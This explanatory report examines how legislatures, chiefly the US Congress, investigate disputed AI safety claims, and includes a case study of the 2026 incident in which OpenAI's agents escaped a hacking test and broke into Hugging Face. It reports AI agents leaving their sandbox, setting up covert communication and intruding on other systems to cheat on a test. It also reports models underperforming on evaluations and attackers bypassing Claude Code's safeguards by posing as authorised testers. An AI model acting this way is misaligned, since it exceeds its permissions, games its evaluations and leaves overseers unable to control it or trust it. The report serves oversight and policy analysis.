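# Legislative oversight of disputed AI safety claims when evidence is thin

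## What is in dispute, and why can a legislature rarely check it?

In legislative oversight, a parliament or congress examines how others have behaved rather than writing law. Committees do most of this work. They send letters, ask for documents, question witnesses and sometimes publish a report. They usually examine government departments, but they also look into private companies, which now include AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These developers train the large models behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI firm, senators of both parties demanded information from OpenAI in September 2026, as ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

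An inquiry of this sort begins with a safety claim, which is a statement by anyone that an AI system or its developer is, or is not, acceptably safe. A company's assurance and a critic's warning both count. An allegation is an assertion of fact against someone that no inquiry has yet tested, while a finding is a conclusion of fact that an inquiry adopts after weighing evidence. An oversight hearing is a committee session held to examine conduct or events, not the text of a bill. Most of what witnesses and members say against a company at such a hearing is allegation, even when it is said under oath or repeated by the committee chair.

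### What a committee is for

The US Constitution does not mention a power to investigate. The Supreme Court inferred one from the power to legislate, reasoning in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress cannot make laws wisely without information and must be able to compel it. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that an inquiry needs a legislative purpose but can cover any subject on which Congress could pass a law. The committee does not have to say beforehand what law it is considering, and judges will not examine its motives.

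Congress may not act as "a law enforcement or trial agency", as the Supreme Court put it in 1957. In 2020 the Court repeated that a committee may not use subpoenas, which are binding orders to testify or hand over documents, to "try" someone for wrongdoing. But it can be hard to tell whether an inquiry is meant to try someone or to inform legislation. In *McGrain*, a lower court decided that the Senate committee wanted to put the Attorney General on trial, while the Supreme Court saw the same inquiry as a study of whether the Justice Department was doing its job. An AI inquiry can also be seen either way, because a committee would need many of the same documents to determine whether a company behaved recklessly and whether the law should make companies stop a test when a model escapes.

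A legislative hearing can end without anyone deciding whether an allegation is true. A criminal trial ends with a verdict on a charge that the prosecutor must prove, whereas a hearing has no charge or verdict and produces a transcript and perhaps a report or a bill. The chair's opening statement usually sets the topic. A trial judge has no stake in the result, but a committee chair belongs to a party, normally the majority party. When House committees question people under oath in private, the chair rules on objections, and those rulings can be appealed only to the full committee. A defendant can call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's, but a witness at a hearing can cross-examine others or submit evidence only if the committee allows it.

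Committees also have reasons to hold hearings that have little to do with facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) lists favourable publicity and electoral support among the purposes of oversight, alongside finding waste and gathering information for future policy. POGO, a watchdog group that trains congressional staff, tells those trying to persuade a member to investigate that "there is no hearing if your boss isn't excited". These motives don't make a committee dishonest, but they make its choice of AI incidents a poor guide to which allegation has the best evidence.

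In a regulator's investigation, permanent specialist staff ask whether a company broke a particular rule. The regulator can usually order changes or impose a fine, and the company can challenge either in court. But the regulator can act only where its rules apply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed, because the company had never released it. A committee of Congress can ask about any model on which Congress could legislate, but it often lacks a standard for judging the answer. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement among members on what the rules for AI should be.

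### Five kinds of claim

Disputes over AI safety mix five kinds of claim, and different evidence would settle each.

The simplest kind of dispute is about what happened in an incident. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to automate much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that the account gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the attackers' tools and the computers they worked from, that investigators usually publish so that others can check whether the same intruder has attacked them. Anthropic has the logs of what the hackers typed and what Claude Code then did, which would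 settle how much of the work the AI performed. The victims have whatever traces remain on their own networks. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). At the December hearing, the committee heard about the incident from the company that had made the claim. CyberScoop reported that the head of Anthropic's red team (staff who attack its models to find weaknesses) told members the campaign showed the danger was more than theoretical.

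Other claims concern what a model can do if someone asks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, gives the example of biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. That result is easy to misquote in either direction, because the tests had not shown that the models help or that they don't. A controlled trial would come closer to settling the question. Testers would give one group of novices the model with its safeguards off, give another group only the internet, and compare how far each gets on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. Unless the model's inner workings are public, only the developer can supply a version without safeguards.

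How a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it for anything harmful is a separate question. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning ones contrary to their developers' intentions, to solve hard tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, replied that the company still took the problem to be mostly prosaic, and that it was not. To settle this, someone would have to run the same model many times on varied tasks, record its intermediate reasoning, and ensure that it could not tell the tests from real work. OpenAI holds the model and the records, and nobody can yet guarantee that a model will not recognise a test.

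Whether safeguards are sufficient is also disputed. Anthropic's report on the spying campaign describes the company's measures against misuse as "generally effective", which may be true. The hackers got past them by persuading Claude Code that it was helping authorised security testers, whereas Murray, who simply asked it for a hacking program, was flatly refused. These two cases do not show how often the safeguards work. Calculating that rate requires the number of attempts they stopped, which the company can count, and the number they missed, which nobody can count fully. Some developers gather what evidence they have into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. But "acceptably" is a judgement about how much risk other people should bear, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established way to check a developer's decision to accept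 a risk before release. A legislature is better equipped to make that judgement than to settle the technical questions, because it has no special skill in measuring risk but routinely decides how much risk the public should tolerate.

Finally, people make claims about what executives knew or intended. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. According to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026), Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless that testing continued after the company had detected the behaviour. ABC News reported a broader claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that same week, that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. OpenAI has reported that the testing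 continued. Whether that was reckless depends on who saw the alerts, what they took them to mean, and whether they could have stopped the run. The evidence would be internal messages and minutes, which the company holds, and sworn testimony from staff, who usually still work there.

In arguments, people treat evidence for one kind of claim as proof of another. They cite an undisputed intrusion as proof that the model is dangerous by nature, and then as proof that the executives did not care. These conclusions may be right, but they need evidence beyond the logs that establish the intrusion.

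### Why the evidence is thin

The company under suspicion holds most of this evidence. Outsiders mostly do not know what went wrong during training or how the models did on internal tests. The leading companies also run models internally that are stronger than anything they sell, which makes claims about past incidents, as well as forecasts, hard to check. By OpenAI's account, an internal-only research model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so the public could not have tried that model.

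Outside experts can't check these claims much better than a committee can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most independent assessments rely on public information and public products. An assessor can rarely learn from these the exact conditions of a company's test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When developers give assessors non-public access, they negotiate each contract individually and can influence what the assessors examine and publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, gives an average of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cautions that the 2025 edition changed the criteria, so the size of the fall is doubtful. The low average is harder to discount, and it is consistent with the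 "systemic opacity" that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found in key areas of the industry.

Tests are also hard to repeat. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so no university can make its own copy to check a result. Two red teams testing the same model may still disagree, because the outcome varies with who is on the team, what instructions they have and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse on a test than they could have, and others in which researchers got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In one study, researchers tuned models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard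 tests barely differed from those of more reliable models, so a committee that asked only for the scores would have missed the extra errors.

Then the object of the inquiry changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company adjusts the model or the software around it. A committee that spends half a year getting documents may end up with a correct account of a system no longer in use. (That account still helps with what executives knew, since the past does not go out of date. It helps much less with whether the current product is safe.)

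Some results are dangerous to publish. A transcript of the pathogen questions that a model answered correctly would help someone who meant harm, and a detailed description of a safeguard helps people get round it. Companies can cite this danger both when it is real and when it is merely convenient, and outsiders often cannot tell which. As Murray pointed out, government cyber agencies publish detailed indicators from Chinese state-sponsored campaigns, so a company that leaves out every such detail should at least explain why.

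Experts who see the same result disagree about what follows from it. Bommasani and colleagues report disagreement over how probable the severe harms are, and they describe the science of AI evaluation as immature. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often must meet a numerical reliability standard. No one can yet give a comparable figure for the chance that an AI model will avoid a particular harmful act, so there is no agreed way to convert a test score into a level of risk.

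### No evidence, withheld evidence, disputed evidence

"There is no evidence" can describe three quite different situations, and a committee that mistakes one for another will reach for the wrong tool.

Sometimes the evidence does not exist, because nobody has run the test or nobody knows how to. A subpoena is useless in that case, and the committee would have to get someone to do the measuring. Companies can obscure the gap by saying "we have no evidence of harm", which may mean that they searched hard and found nothing or that they hardly searched. Even a serious search can miss a great deal when the testers have little time or access.

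Sometimes the evidence exists but its holder has not released it. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's technical report on the breach contained almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. A parallel report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, did quote the models, so their reasoning was on record somewhere. A committee can ask for such material, offer to read it in closed session (without public or press), or compel its disclosure. Critics tend to make the opposite mistake from companies and treat every silence as concealment, even when there is nothing to conceal.

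Both situations feed what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on too little and waiting too long.

Sometimes people interpret the same public evidence differently. Anthropic published the outline of the spying campaign. The hackers had about 30 targets and succeeded against a few, and the AI they used often reported finishing tasks that it had not finished. The company's witness in Congress called this a "proof of concept". Murray found it unsurprising and doubted that Claude Code had worked as reliably as the report implied. The missing logs would narrow that disagreement but not end it, because part of it is about what a few successes against about 30 targets suggest about future attacks.

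## What can a legislature make an AI developer disclose?

A committee of the US Congress can legally force an AI developer to hand over logs, internal messages and test results. It seldom starts by using this power, and a company willing to fight can hold out for months or years. Congress gets most of what it learns from companies by asking. The Congressional Research Service describes staff contacts and requests for briefings as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations.

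The tools escalate roughly from a letter that any member can send to a contempt vote that normally requires a whole chamber. In the table, "ranking member" means the senior member of the minority party on a committee.

| Tool | Who can use it | What refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Bad publicity |
| Briefing or roundtable | Usually a committee or its staff | Bad publicity, or a formal invitation |
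| Voluntary testimony | The committee chair, who schedules hearings | A subpoena, if the chair wants one |
| Transcribed interview | A committee, by agreement with the witness | A subpoena |
| Deposition (sworn questioning in private) | A committee to which its chamber has given this power | Contempt, if a subpoena backs the demand |
| Subpoena | Most House chairs alone; most Senate chairs only with the ranking member's consent or a committee vote | Contempt, a civil lawsuit, or both |
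| Criminal contempt | The full House or Senate, by vote | Up to a year in prison and a fine, if the Justice Department prosecutes and wins |

### Requests

Nobody has to answer a letter. On 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about the Hugging Face breach and asked for answers within two weeks, a deadline with no legal force. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026) counted what was then in motion against the developers: five letters from members of Congress, one committee's request for a briefing, one bill, and one demand from Republican state attorneys general that OpenAI preserve its records. No committee had scheduled a hearing or issued a subpoena. Every fact that members were asking about, the outlet added, had come from a blog post by the company that caused the incident. (That is a little too strong, since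 Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did.)

The House Homeland Security Committee requested a briefing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Briefings usually take place in private and without an oath. A company may speak more frankly in a briefing than on camera, but outsiders have little to check afterwards.

A roundtable is even less formal. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes one that a House Oversight subcommittee held in April 2026 with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. Members raised federal workers' use of chatbots, pornographic fakes, the war with Iran and AI's energy use. One asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", and a think-tank founder replied that he did not think AI would kill us. Many worried about the hacking ability Anthropic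 had announced in its Mythos model. An exchange like this may help members decide what to look into, but they could not have learned from it whether Anthropic's description of Mythos was accurate, because nobody had to produce evidence.

An invitation to testify in public obliges a company to do little, and the company can often influence who testifies. For example, a House committee asked for Anthropic's chief executive, but the head of its red team testified.

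The transcribed interview comes next. Many witnesses who speak to investigators in private do so in this form, according to *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a guide by the law firm Covington. The House's deposition rules do not technically apply to these interviews, so lawyers for the two sides negotiate the terms with those rules in mind.

The most prominent recent example concerns a chip maker, not an AI developer. On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in private and under oath about the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean computing firm that has been investigated over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. In 2025, Huang had said publicly, when he was not under oath, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In the interview, he said that he had seen reports of smuggling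 and did not deny it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

The committees learned much less about the details. By their account, Huang did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the firm, or why it had stopped the sales. *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026) reports that the committees' chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall". Huang repeatedly said Nvidia's general counsel was responsible for these matters, and the Foreign Affairs Committee had arranged to interview the general counsel the next day.

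The majority published its takeaways on the evening of Jensen Huang's interview. Three days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP released the full transcript with a press release, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), in which the chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness". Until then, readers had to rely heavily on his questioners' summary of what he had said.

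A deposition is like such an interview, except that a committee can compel it. In the Congress that ends in January 2027, the House gave this power to every standing committee except Rules. Some Senate committees also have it, including Commerce and Homeland Security. A committee lawyer can do the questioning with no member present, and in the House each party gets equal time. Depositions are useful in a technical dispute because staff can find out early which witnesses have relevant knowledge, and can check any accusation a witness makes against someone else before anyone repeats it in public.

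### Compulsion

A subpoena can be broad. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld one for "all records, correspondence and memoranda" of an organisation on a stated subject, because the committee could not have known what records the organisation kept. A committee investigating an escaped model similarly does not know what a developer calls its alerts or where it stores the model's reasoning, so it can ask for records by subject.

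The recipient of a congressional subpoena usually cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance. It has to refuse, wait for Congress to sue or seek a prosecution, and raise its objections then. Courts have been more willing to hear suits that seek to stop a third party from handing over records. If a committee subpoenaed an outside testing firm such as Irregular, whose test environments figured in the Anthropic and Meta incidents of summer 2026, a developer might sue the firm to stop it from complying.

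Documents are also harder to withhold than testimony. An executive, guilty or innocent, can decline to answer if the answer might help to convict them of a crime. A company has no such right. The right also doesn't cover what existing documents say, although an individual can sometimes invoke it when handing them over would itself be incriminating. If an executive refuses to answer, a committee can vote, by two-thirds, to seek a court order that compels the testimony. Prosecutors then cannot use that testimony, or anything derived from it, against the executive except in a case for perjury or contempt, which could make it harder to prosecute any crime the executive may have committed.

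In 2024, a private chief executive defied a Senate subpoena. Ralph de la Torre ran Steward Health Care, a hospital company that went bankrupt that May. After he declined a Senate committee's invitation, the committee voted on 25 July to subpoena him. He did not appear at the hearing on 12 September. A week later the committee voted 20–0 for criminal contempt, and on 25 September the full Senate agreed unanimously. It was the first time in 53 years that the Senate had held anyone in criminal contempt, according to Inside Political Law's *An Empty Chair and a Not So Empty Threat* (2024).

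The Senate had therefore done its part within two months of the subpoena, and it then had to wait for the Justice Department. By August 2026, 22 months after a referral that no senator opposed, the US attorney had still not acted. That month Cassidy and Sanders (2026), the committee's Republican chair and its ranking member, wrote to the acting Attorney General to ask what had happened.

The Justice Department does not have to prosecute a contempt referral. *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) records that it declined to prosecute Attorney General Merrick Garland after the House referred him in 2024. A conviction might not produce the missing evidence, since its main purpose is to punish. A chamber that wants the documents can sue for them, and a recipient who defies the resulting court order is in contempt of court. A statute allows the Senate to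 bring these suits, while the House relies on court decisions. The House's attempt to question Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, went through a series of conflicting rulings before it ended in 2021 with a closed-door interview. A company could not use McGahn's arguments about the separation of powers, but it could still appeal.

Each chamber can also send its own officer to arrest a witness and hold them until they comply. Neither appears to have done so since the 1930s.

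Congress sometimes declines to enforce its own subpoenas. In 1971 a House subcommittee subpoenaed unused footage from CBS to check whether the network had edited a documentary deceptively. The president of CBS, Frank Stanton, refused on free-speech grounds. The full committee voted 25 to 13 for contempt, but the House sent the matter back to the committee after some members warned of a chilling effect on the press. CBS avoided disclosure without a court ruling in its favor, and an AI developer with enough support in the chamber could do the same.

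### What changes in January 2027

Minority members can only ask for disclosure, because committee chairs, who come from the majority party, largely control hearings and subpoenas. Most House chairs can issue a subpoena on their own after telling or consulting the ranking member. Casar and his colleagues therefore had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to have the heads of AI companies testify under oath. The minority has more say in the Senate, because only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent.

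Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. It has a heading for AI companies and policy, and others for data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses. Its latest entries, from 22 and 23 November, are all about Nvidia, which had reinstated Huang as chief executive days earlier. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Senator Andy Kim wanted Huang and two cabinet secretaries to testify under oath. These statements of intent, made so soon after the reinstatement, are a weak guide to what committees will be doing by the spring.

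A House chair who likes the questions in Casar's letters could put them in a subpoena to OpenAI or its rivals. House subpoenas may expire when a Congress ends, so a new chair would normally reissue any that were outstanding. The resolution that lets most House committees take depositions covers only the current Congress, so the next House would have to grant that power again. The Senate treats itself as a continuing body, so it has less to redo.

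President Trump's appointees will still run the Justice Department after the election, so they would decide whether to prosecute an AI executive whom a Democratic House held in contempt. A civil suit is therefore the more credible threat, and the Senate is better equipped than the House to bring one. Oversight does not always follow party lines, though. The two House chairmen who questioned Huang are Republicans, and they went ahead after Nvidia had reinstated him with what its board called input from senior levels of the government.

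### Lies, evasions and poor memories

Lying to a committee can be a crime with or without an oath. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a wilfully false statement in a committee's investigation carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The section appears to cover interviews with staff as well as hearings. Perjury under section 1621 has the same maximum prison term, but it applies only to sworn testimony given while enough members are in the room, normally two in the House and one in the Senate. An oath gives prosecutors a second possible charge, but it adds less to a witness's legal risk than members imply when they demand one. The committee's authority matters more than the oath because section 1001 covers only inquiries under that authority. A false reply to a letter that minority members sent on their own account probably falls outside it.

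These laws punish false statements of fact, and many statements about safety are not definite enough to be proved false. Suppose an executive repeated under oath Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are "generally effective". A prosecutor would have to prove that the safeguards were not generally effective and that the executive knew this, without a full count of the attacks they missed or a fixed meaning for "generally". Forecasts and promises are even harder to prosecute, unless there is proof that the speaker did not believe them.

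An answer can be true and still mislead. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that the questioner should have noticed the evasion and pressed him. Members of Congress often have about five minutes each to question a witness, which makes it difficult to press for a full answer.

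"I do not recall" is false only if the witness does recall, and proving that usually takes a document or another witness. All 138 of Huang's answers may have been honest, since the head of a very large company may well not know how many chips one customer bought.

Wilfully defying a committee's subpoena is a separate offence, a misdemeanour under 2 U.S.C. 192, and courts have read "wilfully" to mean deliberately, with no need to show bad faith. But a witness who turns up and answers vaguely has not clearly refused. To build a case, the committee has to explain how the question relates to its inquiry if the witness objects, rule on the objection, and tell the witness to answer. The Supreme Court overturned a contempt conviction in 1957 because a committee had not made the relevance of its questions clear.

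Committees do better with questions whose answers someone can check. In their letter, the Democrats asked OpenAI how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had taken unauthorised action outside its boundaries. Staff could compare that number with the logs. The Democrats also asked OpenAI to commit to guardrails before it pursues AI that improves itself, but a yes would have been nearly worthless as evidence.

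### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

A developer will often object that the information a committee wants is a trade secret. Congress has generally maintained that only constitutional privileges bind its committees. On that view, a committee may choose to respect or override even attorney-client privilege. No constitutional privilege protects trade secrets, so an outright refusal on that ground would be weak. Company lawyers could cite the Supreme Court's 2020 remark that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep "common law and constitutional privileges", but the remark was not binding and its meaning is unclear.

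When lawyer–client material is at issue, committees weigh how relevant it is and whether they can get it elsewhere. The same test would work fairly well for AI developers' secrets. A model's logged reasoning during a break-in is directly relevant to the dispute, and the developer may be the only one who has it. The committee would learn much less about the break-in from the recipe for training the model, which is worth far more to a competitor.

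Committees can take sensitive evidence in closed session. Senate rules allow this for national defence secrets and for some trade secrets that the government has obtained in confidence. In the House, a committee can normally release such evidence only by majority vote. This rule protects a company from disclosure by a single member, but not by a majority of the committee.

A committee can investigate a dangerous finding without seeing its technical details. If a developer's model found a weakness in encryption that banks rely on, for example, the committee would have good reason to ask who knew, when they told the government, and what the company had done to keep the method for exploiting it from leaking. It should probably not ask for the method itself, because each extra copy increases the risk of theft. If members needed assurance that the weakness was real, government specialists with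 security clearances could examine it and report back in a classified briefing. But only the government can classify information, and a company's claim that a finding is too dangerous to share with Congress has no legal force on its own.

### Outside the United States

Committees of the British and Canadian Houses of Commons can send for "persons, papers and records". On paper, this power is broader than that of Congress. The US Supreme Court has described Parliament's power to punish contempt as a mixture of legislative and judicial authority, and Congress has no judicial authority. In practice, the British Commons does little to enforce its power. It last fined someone in 1666, and when it found the political adviser Dominic Cummings in contempt in 2019 for refusing to give evidence, it only admonished him. Canada's House went further in 2024, when it called a government contractor, Kristian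 Firth, to the bar of the chamber, where he answered members' questions.

The European Parliament has weaker powers. Article 226 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it set up committees of inquiry, but only into breaches of EU law or maladministration in applying it. It can invite a company's executives but cannot force them to attend.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, dealt with all three legislatures in disputes over personal data and disinformation. He declined repeated invitations from a British committee in 2018 and sent a subordinate. In 2019 he ignored a Canadian committee's summons. He appeared in person only at the European Parliament, which could not have compelled him. Its leaders asked all their questions first, and he then chose which to answer in the time that remained. Neither the British nor the Canadian House of Commons could do much about his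 absence while he stayed in the United States, where most of the leading Western AI developers also have their headquarters. A British or Canadian committee has most leverage over those companies through their local staff and their wish to do business in the country.

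## How did Congress handle the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No one had told them to, and both companies say the agents did it to cheat on the test.

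Over the next ten weeks, members of Congress sent OpenAI a series of letters and held a hearing on rogue agents at which nobody from the company testified. Most of what they learned about the breach came from OpenAI or from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had given six days of supervised access.

### July: bills before inquiries

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. Two days later, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), some lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a bipartisan group of six House members proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful ones. The following week Senator Maria Cantwell cited the breach and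 discussed the need for strong federal testing of AI at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. Nobody in Congress had yet investigated the breach, but a law requiring audits could be sensible whether or not OpenAI had been careless.

The details came out slowly. AI executives at other firms were demanding them by 24 July, when OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions on 23 July. On 28 July the company said its models had also got into accounts on other services. Altman was due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, that week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*).

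The first formal request seems to have come on 31 July, when Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing. Their letter has no list of questions and no deadline (House Homeland Security Democrats, 2026). The two were worried that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had apparently not noticed at the time.

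### The House Democrats' questions

The letters of 10 August were much more specific. Twenty-nine House Democrats signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 of them also signed a separate letter to Anthropic about three intrusions by its own models. Press coverage attributed the letters to 51 House Democrats, a figure that goes back to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), but 51 is the total number of signatures. OpenAI received 23 questions, as the text from Rep. Casar's office (2026) shows, and Anthropic received a separate set of 17. Both companies had until 24 August to answer and to publish their logs.

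The members could ask only about what they had heard of. Several of their questions to OpenAI, including those about the timeline, referred to "the agent" because they had understood from the July disclosures that there was only one. By the end of August, the published reports described about 1,200 agents working together. The members also asked OpenAI to confirm or deny press reports, such as a Reuters story that monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests. Their last question was what OpenAI still did not know about the incident, which was a good question because the company holds all the evidence.

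Anthropic had classed its incidents as operational failures, not misalignment, because it said its models believed the internet they were using was simulated. The published support for this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning. In the letter to Anthropic, also released by Rep. Casar's office, the members pointed out that the company's own researchers had found that such reasoning often leaves out what is really driving a model. They then asked one of the best technical questions, which was whether Anthropic had tested the belief in any other way. Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline that it had run follow-up experiments, but according to Casar (2026) it gave very little information about the results.

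### OpenAI's account, and its answer to the House

OpenAI missed the deadline. It published a technical report on 26 August, with a summary called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and answered the House Democrats on 31 August.

By this account, some agents found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet during training in May, two months before the breach. OpenAI had allowed neither. One of its teams saw some of this in late May. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It made repairs and then restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and in contact with one another, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked it to Hugging Face a day later.

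The summary is important to the argument about blame because OpenAI wrote in it that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know of the agents' message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communications. The company said it was still reviewing how that had happened.

To explain the agents' behaviour, OpenAI also said that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks rarely gave up, it said, and some strayed further the more effort they spent. It said most already had the answer they needed but carried on because they misjudged how OpenAI would score it, so the break-in did not improve their results. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and said it had locked away the main model involved, delayed some of its largest training runs and tightened its monitoring.

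In its reply to the House, OpenAI referred members to this material, a talk it had given at a security conference, and the reports by METR, Redwood and other companies. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" on 2 September. He said OpenAI had not released the logs or disclosed how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or how often a model in use inside the company had overstepped its limits in the past year. He said it also had not disclosed whether it had told law enforcement, what had happened to the data and passwords the agents took, or how it had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities.

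That judgement is a little harsh on the published report, which answers a fair number of the 23 questions. It gives most of the dates members requested, identifies the model that did most of the damage, and explains why OpenAI thinks the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI mainly left out the counts, which members would need to tell whether July was an exception. Casar had more reason to complain about the missing counts than about the logs, which may contain details that would help other attackers.

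He told Anthropic that its reply was also insufficient and gave both companies until 15 September to send better ones. It is unclear whether either company did.

### Three senators write

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent Altman seven questions on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. In the letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), he alleged that the operation had been wider than OpenAI had admitted. He cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

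Blumenthal's evidence is uneven. Some of it comes from METR's report and *The New York Times*, and some from posts on X and a thread on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. The agents' description of themselves suggests, but does not prove, where the German posts came from. Blumenthal presented all of this as "new evidence", though he put the main allegations to OpenAI as questions.

Blumenthal and Casar also disagree about how much of the operation the outside investigators' data covered. Blumenthal, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood data on a single week. Casar wrote that they had data on the two and a half weeks from 26 June to 13 July. The one-week figure may come from confusing the period the data covered with the six days the investigators had access to it. Either way, they could not examine what the agents did in May or the agents' later break-in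 to OpenAI's own systems.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a formal investigation as chair of the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that covers disaster management. His letter was dated 9 September, according to a Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He asked 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October, and requested a wide range of documents. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he sought internal messages and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions, and he too objected that the outside investigators had seen too little. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report.

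These requests were sensible, since neither OpenAI's report nor METR's had supplied what they sought. But Hawley also justified the inquiry with warnings from Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If they are right, that risk is a much bigger problem for Congress than the breach, but their estimate is not evidence about whether anyone at OpenAI behaved recklessly in July.

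On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, instead asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess OpenAI's models. This would have given the evidence to people able to interpret it. OpenAI answered both senators' inquiries with a single statement to reporters. In it, the company called the breach "an important moment for AI safety" and said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. As quoted by ABC News, the statement did not mention access for the agencies or the charge of recklessness.

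### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee met on 30 September, the day before he was due to receive answers. Senators therefore questioned witnesses about the breach without the documents he had requested. On 29 September, he had also announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design.

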